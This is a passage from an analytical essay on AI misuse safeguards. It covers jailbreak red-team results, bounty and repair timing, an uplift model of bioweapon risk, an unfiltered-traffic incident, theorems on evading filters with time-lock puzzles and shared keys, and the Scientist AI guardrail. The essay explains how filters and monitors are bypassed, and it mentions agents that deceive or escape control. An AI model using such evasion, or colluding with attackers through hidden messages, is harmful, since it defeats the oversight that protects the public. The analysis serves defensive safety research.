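Another reason for caution is that the toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Even if the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to about 300,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

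Luo and Han's study has similar limits. They tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, that blocked the prompt, altered it, or blocked the answer. The attacker saw only the model's text, sent one message per attempt, and had a fixed number of attempts, from 5 to 80. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection while leaving ordinary answers almost as good as before.

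This is useful evidence that layers help against known attacks. However, Luo and Han compared the defences using five representative attacks, chosen by how well they worked on undefended models. A determined adversary would choose whichever attack worked best against the defences in place, and could spread it over a long conversation. Luo and Han point out that attackers with fewer restrictions could also use every attack in their restricted setting, so the measured success rates are better read as a minimum.

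According to Business Standard, Anthropic raised a broader objection to this kind of test in a paper of 13 November 2026, arguing that single prompts and refusal rates can give a misleading picture of a model's safety. A model may refuse a request at first but give in after several follow-up questions. A harmful purpose may also become clear only from the whole conversation, as when someone plans a romance scam through questions that each look harmless. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

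That rule makes a large difference over a long conversation. A model that gives a bad answer on 1% of turns, independently each time, fails about 18% of 20-turn conversations. Anthropic's criticism covers model behaviour in general, including how a model should respond to someone who is suicidal, so it isn't direct evidence of how long weapons safeguards last. But it applies to any safeguard that developers test only one message at a time.

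The paper also cautions that a language model used as an automated judge may mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful information follows. Luo and Han relied on automated judges, as did Zhang and colleagues, although the latter checked 200 labels by hand.

### How one expert's work reaches novices

AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one its expert found, but a novice can also copy a finished jailbreak. AISI's 10-minute result came from this kind of reuse, as the expert only had to find and apply an attack that somebody else had made public. If 1,000 people copy a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search time averages about 25 seconds per user.

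Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's test used building blocks from public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find these in about 15 minutes with a simple search. Its dollar figures measure the cost of finding an attack with its own toolkit, not the price of a jailbreak. Someone who buys or copies a jailbreak may pay much less than the person who found it.

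A novice can also switch to a model that is easier to break. Timm and colleagues found that the strongest model they tested cost more than 100 times as much to break as the weakest. A strong safeguard on one model therefore does little to stop someone who can get equally useful help from another for $58.

### Bounties and repairs

Developers try to close a shared jailbreak before many people can use it. AISI lists faster discovery and repair among the reasons the best safeguards have improved. Luo and Han's results show the effect on old attacks. One family of well-known attacks got answers to none of the questions from GPT-4o and at most 1% from Claude Sonnet 4, fewer than plain requests did. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have already blocked the exact wording.

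How much a quick repair helps depends on how long attackers take to find the next jailbreak. Suppose an expert starts looking for a new jailbreak whenever the developer closes the last one. If each search takes 7 hours and each repair comes 24 hours after the jailbreak is first used, the expert has a working jailbreak for 24 hours out of every 31, or 77% of the time. Cutting the repair time to 2 hours reduces that share to 22%. Raising the search time to 100 hours, with the repair time still at 24 hours, reduces it to 19%.

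This assumes that the developer notices the attack. A jailbreak on a public forum is easy to find, but one that a small group keeps private may work for months. Developers offer bounties to pay skilled people to look for weaknesses and report them. A bounty can persuade a hobbyist or someone who would otherwise sell a jailbreak, but it is unlikely to persuade a government's hackers or someone who wants to build a weapon. Bounty programmes can also miss universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic's did.

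A fix may stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones. Improvements can also be limited to one subject. The attacks chosen by experts included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

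Anthropic gave up one chance to find and fix weaknesses before release when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern within AISI and the British government.

Neither AISI nor Anthropic has said their cooperation is over, and the Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that AISI continues to work closely with Anthropic. Restricted access to Mythos 5.1 limits who could exploit a weakness that AISI might have found. AISI may still get to test the model, but any resulting repairs will come after vetted users have started using it.

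## How much risk does the delay remove?

A safeguard that would eventually fail can still prevent harm if attackers give up first. Someone willing to spend six months on a weapon may not spend another three getting past a classifier. How much harm this prevents depends on how long attackers will keep working, what they could do without the model, and how much the model would help them. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an uplift model, which uses the time needed to evade the safeguards to estimate yearly harm.

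### How the uplift model works

The model is about novices trying to create a dangerous pathogen. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the average damage from a successful one, D. They also estimate how long people persist, which the model represents as f_T(t), the probability density of the time T that someone invests before stopping. The success curve p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds. Expected yearly damage is then

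R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, giving more weight to the more common levels of persistence.

The developer makes this calculation with different success curves. One, p_none, assumes that no AI assistant exists, p_pre assumes an assistant without safeguards, and p_post assumes one with safeguards. The uplift from the guarded assistant is

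U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre. This looks like a misprint, because the definitions require p_none. With p_pre, the uplift could never be positive, however weak the safeguards were.

Safeguards enter the calculation through the evasion cost E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past them for r requests. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model reaches r requests after r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same point later:

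p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker would make 60 requests in 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 90 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 120 that they would otherwise have had on day 30. The success curve shifts to the right, and an attacker who gives up before day 120 never reaches that chance of success.

To measure E, the developer pays a red team to extract answers to a set of harmful requests. The red-teamers should be better at this than novices, and they may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Both differences tend to make evasion look easier than it is, so the developer is more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it. Clymer and colleagues measure the delay from account bans separately and have experts adjust it for illegal tricks that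 paid testers can't use.

### An invented case

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and let D be 1, so that the risk equals the expected number of successes per year. Half of the attackers give up after 30 days, 30% after 90 days and 20% after 180 days. Evading the safeguards takes 90 days, regardless of how many requests the attacker then makes. Any attacker can also work without the model.

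| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 180 days | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Without AI, the risk is 10 × (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 0.16. The other totals are calculated the same way. With the guarded model, the 90-day attackers would spend all their time on evasion, so they do better without it. The 180-day attackers have 90 days left to work with the model, which gives them a 10% chance.

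The unguarded model therefore adds 0.54 successes a year, compared with 0.10 for the guarded model. The safeguards remove 81% of the uplift, even though every attacker could defeat them in 90 days.

The safeguards remove all the uplift for people who stop at 90 days, but only 67% of it for the most patient group, whose uplift falls from 0.30 to 0.10. This group accounts for all the remaining uplift.

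The calculation also has to allow for attackers working without the model. The shifted curve alone gives the 90-day attackers no chance of success, because the delay leaves them no time to use the model, and the guarded risk would come out at 0.20 instead of 0.26. A developer using the formula should check that it never gives attackers a lower chance of success than they would have with no AI.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to evade the safeguards. If success rates rise evenly between the points in the table, a 30-day delay removes about 40% of the uplift, and a one-day delay removes just over 1%. AISI's expert needed about seven hours to evade the better-defended system's safeguards. That delay would make almost no difference to a project lasting months, so such a safeguard helps only if novices take far longer than the expert or never succeed. If somebody shares a universal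 jailbreak that novices can copy, evasion takes almost no time and the uplift returns to 0.54.

The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of these percentages, so a developer can estimate what share of the uplift its safeguards remove without knowing how many would-be bioterrorists there are. But it can't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable without estimates of both. Ten serious attempts a year is surely too many for biological weapons, so suppose there is one per century and that a success does as much economic damage as Covid-19. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* quotes an estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output for that pandemic. With the success rates above, the unguarded model would add about $7.5 billion a year in expected damage. The safeguards would cut that by 81%, but the remaining $1.4 billion or so a year would still be a large expected loss.

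### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time, but a capable assistant might lead more people to try. If the guarded model in the invented case raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the guarded risk would rise from 0.26 to 0.39, and the uplift from 0.10 to 0.23.

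They also treat attempts as independent. That assumption would be badly wrong if one group succeeded and published its method, because every later attempt would then be more likely to succeed.

Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. A real assistant might also save an attacker money, or point out a mistake the attacker would never have noticed. The formula also errs in the other direction, by treating an answer obtained through a jailbreak as no worse than one from an unguarded model. Anthropic has found that disguising a request can make the model much less competent.

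The model also assumes that attackers using a guarded assistant make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. A sensible attacker would skip the questions that the classifiers block most reliably and look for those answers elsewhere, perhaps in an open-weight model. The delay would then be shorter than the formula predicts. Letting the red team choose the easiest requests partly corrects for this.

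A related assumption is that novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. This is reasonable if the laboratory work is slow and each question depends on the last result, but less so at the planning stage, when someone might read fifty answers in an afternoon.

Finally, Clymer and colleagues assume that no novice can cause large-scale harm through this route in less than two weeks of work. This assumption seems reasonable for growing a pathogen but is often false for computer attacks.

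### One month to respond

The estimate can go out of date as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep testing the safeguards after release and correct any dangerous deployment within a month. The developer can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by AISI, which helped write the paper, suggests a jailbreak bounty as one source of the continuous risk signal that this policy requires.

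To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a deployment in which novices start projects at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Attackers who are partway through a project keep their progress and then advance as fast as someone using an unguarded model. With the researchers' example inputs, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, which leaves two months to spare.

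The lag exists because an attacker who gets answers from a jailbreak still has to do the work. In the hypothetical case, an attacker who starts on the day the jailbreak appears has no chance of success after 30 days and only a 10% chance after 90.

But the three-month lag was not measured, and it would be much shorter if the risk was just under the threshold before the jailbreak appeared, because a small increase would then be enough to cross it. Closing a jailbreak also doesn't remove the answers an attacker has already saved. An attacker with a month of access could save enough material for a six-month project. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that extra requests are of little use, so that assumption matters more here than anywhere else in the argument.

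The month also starts only when the developer notices the jailbreak. In May 2025, Anthropic said its methods for finding jailbreaks included classifiers that examine traffic after the event. By February 2026, it had given this monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. It relied more on a bounty programme, which averaged over 100 active participants a month, and on contractors who search forums and black markets. These methods are unlikely to reveal a jailbreak that a small group keeps private.

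Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. In February it reported that it knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025. It had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside red-teamers reported privately.

Access on even one day in ten could be a lot for a patient attacker, since it adds up to 18 days over a 180-day period. If each question depends on the result of the last and the attacker can use only one answer per day of access, they get 18 answers, which is probably fewer than a novice needs. If they can ask three questions per day of access, they get 54 answers, and the safeguards have done little except make them wait.

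### When a few answers are enough

Anthropic's reasoning depends on attackers needing a great deal of help. It expects a novice's biological weapons project to take months and to involve dozens of queries over weeks or more. A jailbreak that works once or produces vague answers would be of limited use to such a project, so Anthropic concentrates on jailbreaks that are universal and leave the model's abilities largely intact.

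Anthropic admits that it can't be confident how much risk the delay removes, because someone might obtain a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without asking the model anything else. It says its classifiers would still reduce the risk in this case, since they are also meant to block brief harmful exchanges, but it is less confident of the protection.

Another reason to doubt that long projects always need long conversations is that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, as thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report, from August 2026. If so, a single good answer might be enough to restart the project. In the uplift model, E(r) would then matter only for a very small r, and the attacker could manage with a jailbreak that works for one question.

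Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and they leave very fast harms as an open problem. The criminals who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours would have finished long before a monthly deadline. To stop attacks like these, a developer has to block the harmful exchange itself or limit who can use the capability.

Computer attacks are also difficult to test for because there are so many kinds. A red team can cover the main steps towards making a particular pathogen with a limited set of questions, but it can't try every useful hacking request. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. The developer would still need evidence or expert judgement to support that inference.

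### Experts and governments

The uplift model could cover experts, but with very different inputs. A government laboratory might work on a weapon for three years, so a 90-day delay would use up about 8% of its time, compared with half for the most patient novice in the invented case. The laboratory could also employ people to find jailbreaks, so evading the safeguards would probably be easier for it.

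On the other hand, such a laboratory might gain little from the model, because it could already make known weapons without it. Anthropic uses this reasoning in its August report, according to thezvi, who objects that making a difficult task much easier matters even for people who could have done it anyway. A government that can finish in one year instead of five might start a programme it would otherwise have rejected.

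New kinds of weapon are a separate problem because even experts might need the model to develop them. In February, Anthropic separately assessed the risk of moderately resourced, expert-backed teams developing such weapons, and rated it low but with substantial uncertainty. The rating relied on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and hardly at all on delay. This part of the safety argument therefore weakens as models improve. Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses, partly because blocking those uses could obstruct valuable research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any set of safeguards could make the risk very low without restricting science too much.

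Many developers' safety thresholds are also based on how much a model helps novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks largely require uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to use non-experts. So a model could stay below such a threshold even if it gave serious help to a trained virologist.

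### Has anyone filled in the numbers?

Developers have not published a full calculation of how much risk their safeguards remove, but they have published several of the inputs. Uplift trials are the closest thing to a measured success curve. In one trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied them anyway because it could no longer rule out the need.

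These scores can't simply replace p_pre and p_none. They measure the quality of a written plan, and every plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic says it is hard to translate such results into the help an attacker would get over months of real work. Similarly, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how safeguards change the help that biology assistants give, but its measurements don't establish the probability of misuse or a reduction in biological risk.

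Anthropic's February assessment rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Readers can't check a verbal rating like this by changing one input and recalculating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review from December 2025, found a similar gap in a framework that sets its threshold at "material uplift". The review notes that studies could measure uplift, but that the framework doesn't specify how much counts as material.

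The August report does give some probabilities for new kinds of weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes a well-resourced attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Thezvi reports overall estimates ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

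The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of Covid-19, so using the $13.8 trillion figure, the expected loss would be between about $700 million and $276 billion a year. thezvi considers even the upper estimate too low. He thinks large states would attempt such a weapon more often if they expected to succeed, and that Anthropic worries too little about accidental release, given its history. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

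That last objection matters most for judging safeguards. The probabilities are for the catastrophe as a whole. They don't measure how much risk the model adds or how much safeguards reduce that added risk, so they can't be used to work out how much risk the delay removes.

Researchers outside the companies have done more to quantify the risk from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios and estimates how much AI adds to the expected harm in each. It separates several kinds of uplift, such as more attacks and more effective ones. Some of the estimates come from language models used in place of human experts, and the researchers warn against basing decisions on the estimates without further validation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that developers define their misuse thresholds by expected harm, using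 risk models that separate the harm expected without AI from the harm AI adds. The estimate would depend on how the developer releases the AI model as well as on the model's abilities, so better safeguards would lower it.

### When the safeguards are not running

All these calculations assume that the safeguards are switched on. Clymer and colleagues make this a separate claim in their safety case and support it mainly with the developer's commitment to keep the safeguards in place. In February, Anthropic said that a period when its output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through would be somewhat like one when a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare.

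The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from people whom contractors had hired to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people took part in 133 million exchanges. According to thezvi, the system left the traffic unfiltered because it was labeled for internal use.

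Those 50,000 people could get past the classifiers with no effort. Very few of them, if any, probably wanted a weapon, and the public could not use this route. But when Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, the gap was open and the company didn't know about it. The rating for known weapons rose after the disclosure, but no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

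Anthropic's main concern is that there may be other gaps like this one. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. If someone did get past the classifiers, thezvi thinks there is a good chance they would have bypassed them in a similar way instead of using a jailbreak. A red team that measures only how long the classifiers resist attack would miss such gaps, and the developer would overestimate the delay.

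## Can a filter judge a model more capable than itself?

A filter may be too weak to interpret what it is checking. Developers want filters that need little compute, and Anthropic's January 2026 system uses only about 1% of the compute needed to run the model it guards. The model can therefore work out things that the filter can't, and an attacker can try to disguise a harmful request so that only the model can decode it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can reliably detect such requests. It concludes that an AI system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence and can't come from a separate filter.

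### Messages that take time to open

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. Creating the puzzle is quick.

The best-known version squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 77 and the starting number is 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. Each squaring starts from the last result, so someone who wants the result after 1,000 squarings has to do them in order, and extra processors don't help.

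The creator has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. They multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, and find that 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. So a thousand squarings give the same result as raising 2 to the 16th power, which takes only four squarings and gives the answer, 9. Anyone can factor 77, so a real puzzle replaces 77 with the product of two enormous primes, a number nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

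Nobody has proved that these puzzles are secure, so Ball and colleagues have to assume it. A large quantum computer would break the squaring version, but cryptographers have proposed others that might be secure against one.

### The prompt-filter theorem

Suppose a filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Whoever trained the filter could send the model test prompts but couldn't look at its weights. The filter must let through nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. The innocent prompts must also be varied.

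Ball and colleagues prove that for any such supply of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing prompts that make it give harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

People can phrase an innocent request in many ways, and choosing among them is a little like flipping coins. The proof replaces the coin flips with a locked message that looks just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like an ordinary request. Ball and colleagues then construct a model that finds the message, spends the time needed to unlock it, and follows it. A fast filter can't unlock the message in time, and without unlocking it, the filter can't detect that the message is there.

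In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain what "much faster" means in the theorem. If the model can take t steps one after another, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If t is one million and ε is one half, t^ε is 1,000, so the theorem would not cover a filter allowed 100,000 steps, a tenth of the model's number. The result is about how the model's and filter's step counts grow as the puzzles get harder, so putting Anthropic's 1% into the formula can't show whether the theorem covers its system.

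A cascade of text classifiers wouldn't solve the problem, because its fast first stage would be no more likely to flag the hidden requests than innocent ones.

Checking the model's answer would help, though. In this proof, the model answers the hidden request just as an ordinary model without safeguards would if the request were made openly. If the request was for weapon instructions, the answer would contain them in plain text, and an output classifier could catch them. Ball and colleagues therefore need a separate argument against output filters.

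### Harm that the answer doesn't reveal

Ball and colleagues prove that for any harmless model, there could be another model that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the harmless model's. Both models take about the same time to run. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. The result therefore covers filters that use more compute than the model.

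In this proof, the answer contains the locked message, and the puzzle that locks it is too hard for the filter to solve. A hidden measure of harm unlocks the message and rates the answer based on the message's contents. The model and the filter may have learned from examples of harmful answers, but neither can use the measure to check a new one. Ball and colleagues think of the measure as the world, where an answer's consequences eventually appear. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of customer.

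The theorem depends heavily on this assumption. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A novice who wants a weapon recipe needs instructions they can read, and a classifier can usually read them too. The theorem is more relevant to harms that depend on something outside the text, such as the phishing email whose malicious web page the model never processes.

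A user could also apply more computing power to an answer than the filter did. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, concludes that output filters fail if they have less computing power than the environment that receives the answer. That environment includes the user.

### Shared secrets and rewritten prompts

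Prompt filters do even worse if the model is working with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no efficient prompt filter can detect their messages, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The same is true if the model has a public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the model can decrypt with its private key. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions than the time-lock theorem, but they also need the model to cooperate. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such cooperation may be uncommon today.

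Some filters rewrite a prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues use research on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify where a text came from, to show that this can also fail. If a watermark can survive a certain set of edits, a harmful instruction can too. But no known watermark provably survives every edit, so a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly enough might still work.

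### How much does this matter for real models?

The prompt-filter theorem proves that no fast filter works for every possible model. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the one in the proof is a new model, built around an ordinary one to respond to hidden messages. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether any model in use today is vulnerable, or how many real models behave this way.

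Ball and colleagues reply that a filter may come from someone who can't see inside the model, so it should work with any model. This is a good argument if the filter belongs to a regulator or to a company that has bought access to somebody else's model. It is weaker for a developer such as Anthropic, which trained both the model and the filter and can examine both sets of weights.

Accepting more false positives would help little against the prompts in the theorem's proof. These harmful prompts look like innocent ones, so a filter that rejects 1% of innocent prompts of the same kind will catch only about 1% of the harmful ones. To stop 90% of the harmful prompts, it would have to reject about 90% of the innocent ones.

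Real jailbreaks rarely imitate innocent prompts this well, and many look odd enough that a filter can block them without blocking many honest users. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, stopped most machine-written jailbreaks with only a small rise in refusals. A business can also limit what its users send. If a bank's assistant accepts only choices from a short menu, the prompts aren't varied enough to hide a puzzle.

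Ball and colleagues respond to the charge that their models are contrived by citing an example from the history of cryptography. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Experts had once regarded the flaw as a theoretical edge case. The comparison is a fair warning, but the flaw was already in the contracts, whereas someone would have to build the model described in the proof.

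Later attacks are stronger evidence for the warning. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers inspired by the theorem exploited the difference in power between filter and model to get forbidden answers from Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, none of which was built to cooperate. In small experiments for the peer-reviewed paper, 34% of 1,097 known jailbreaks got past one open-weight input filter and 79% got past another, and attacks based on the theory usually did better.

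The attack on the commercial models didn't use any real cryptography, according to its lead researcher, Jaiden Fairoze. A somewhat more capable filter might therefore stop it, whereas the puzzles in the proof would defeat every filter below the required speed. None of the results covers a filter that reads the model's internal activations, and the time-lock theorem doesn't cover a prompt filter that can match the model's computing power. Quanta Magazine therefore overstates the results when it says they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

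*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) looked for a lower limit on harm in practice. The researchers put several simple filters around a range of current models and gave the filters more and more attempts to find a safe answer. Harmful answers became rarer but levelled off above zero in every case. This is weak evidence of a real limit, because the researchers identified harm by keywords. An answer that mentions a dangerous subject while refusing could count as harmful, and no amount of filtering would remove that error.

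### Does judgement have to be inside the model?

The theorems apply to filters that have access only to prompts and answers. A linear probe has more information, because it reads the activations of the model it guards. In the prompt-filter proof, the model has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the hidden request. Once the model has done so and is processing the request, a probe might detect this in the activations without solving the puzzle itself.

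The probe isn't guaranteed to succeed. Somebody who built a hostile model might also be able to disguise its activations, and a probe trained on ordinary jailbreaks might miss such an unusual one. But the theorems don't rule out the probe's success. A developer also trains the probe separately, without changing the model's weights, so its judgement is separate from the model's even though it relies on the model's computation.

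This also weakens the practical conclusion of the peer-reviewed paper. Ball and colleagues no longer mention judgement in the abstract or the conclusion, but argue that effective filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much compute as the model, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. They make a strong case for access, which they reasonably want government auditors to have. Their case for equal compute is weaker, since a probe uses a tiny fraction of the model's compute and the theorems don't prove that a text filter with equal compute would work.

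They also don't prove that judgement would work any better inside the model. The tests of trained character give reasons to doubt that it would, and so does Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts that bring out bad behaviour.

### Why trust the filter and not the model?

Marinov and Fitzgerald describe two problems with avoiding the time-lock theorem by building a prompt filter as capable as the model. If the developer can trust the filter, it could use the filter in place of the model. If it can't, it has two systems to make safe instead of one.

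One answer is that a filter can, because its task is narrower. The model has to help with almost anything a user asks, and its developer has to balance that help against refusals. The filter only has to give a score, so it can't replace the model. An attacker who deceives the filter gets a request past it but doesn't get weapon instructions from it.

Some tasks are so narrow that the filter doesn't need to be intelligent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces on an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write text). For instance, software could stop an agent from paying out more than $500 without a manager's approval. The agent may be far more capable than the software, but it can't persuade the software to make an exception, because the software only compares two numbers. However,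 each rule covers only one kind of requirement, and it is unclear whether existing rules cover everything that businesses need.

A narrower policy is more likely to be exactly enforceable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any text. For such a model, a guard can block everything a policy forbids and allow everything else only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a $500 limit, but not for a ban on programs that would ever delete a customer's files, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do.

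*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that run programs. No algorithm can block all dangerous programs while allowing all safe ones, and no finite blacklist can cover all the dangerous ones. This limit would apply even to a filter much more capable than the agent, because it doesn't come from a gap in capability. A filter could still block every program it can't prove safe, but it would then block many useful programs too, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that such exclusions can create risks of their own.

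Another answer to the problem of trust is to train the filter separately from the model. An attacker then needs one input that defeats both the model and the filter, which is harder to find if their weaknesses differ. However, Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an attacker might design inputs to fool an equally powerful filter.

A developer could go further and train the filter in a way that gives better reasons to trust it, which is the idea behind Scientist AI.

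### The Scientist AI guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. They mainly worry that capable AI agents may deceive people or escape human control, though they also want the system to help prevent misuse. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and it would affect the world only through its answers.

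Scientist AI would be trustworthy because of how it is trained. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies, and then learns to give answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data. If a website claims that a chemical is safe, the system would record that somebody made the claim and separately estimate whether it is true.

As a guardrail, it would check an agent's action before the agent carried it out. Safety rules are often vague, so it would first consider their plausible interpretations. It would then estimate the probability that the action breaks the rules under at least one of these interpretations, and block the action if that probability was too high.

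Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use that AI if such a guardrail existed. The best reply is that predicting the effects of an action is different from carrying out a long task, so a company might want an agent to run its software and a predictor to check the agent's riskiest steps. Bengio and colleagues also expect some developers to build agents whatever the risks.

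Ball and colleagues also object that some harms only become apparent when someone acts, and conclude that a safe system will sometimes need agency of its own. But nobody should take a possibly catastrophic action to find out whether it is harmful. A guardrail that can estimate its own uncertainty can block the action instead, though it will then also block some harmless ones.

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would build the guardrail by further training an existing language model. This is practical, but it removes much of the reason to trust the guardrail, because the existing model learned by imitating people. They also say more research is needed on whether even the full design could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

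Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, provide a more formal argument for the full design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from the nonprofit that released the paper, presents it as a safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals. The guardrail in this version compares the probability of harm if the system acts, p₁, with the probability if it does nothing, p₀. It blocks the action if

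log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is the limit the developer has chosen. If acting would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the left side is about 1.65, so a limit of 1 would block the action. The comparison with doing nothing keeps the guardrail from blaming an action for harm that would probably have happened anyway.

The predictor could defeat this check by reporting a low probability for an action it should recognise as harmful. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors have this pattern of errors. Training would also not directly encourage the pattern, because it would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that, under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

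The proof doesn't address Ball and colleagues' theorem because it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute. A filter that lacks the time to solve a puzzle makes that kind of mistake. The proof also excludes people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. The 2026 paper therefore gives developers a reason to expect that the guardrail won't lie, but they would still need other evidence that it can catch a determined attacker.

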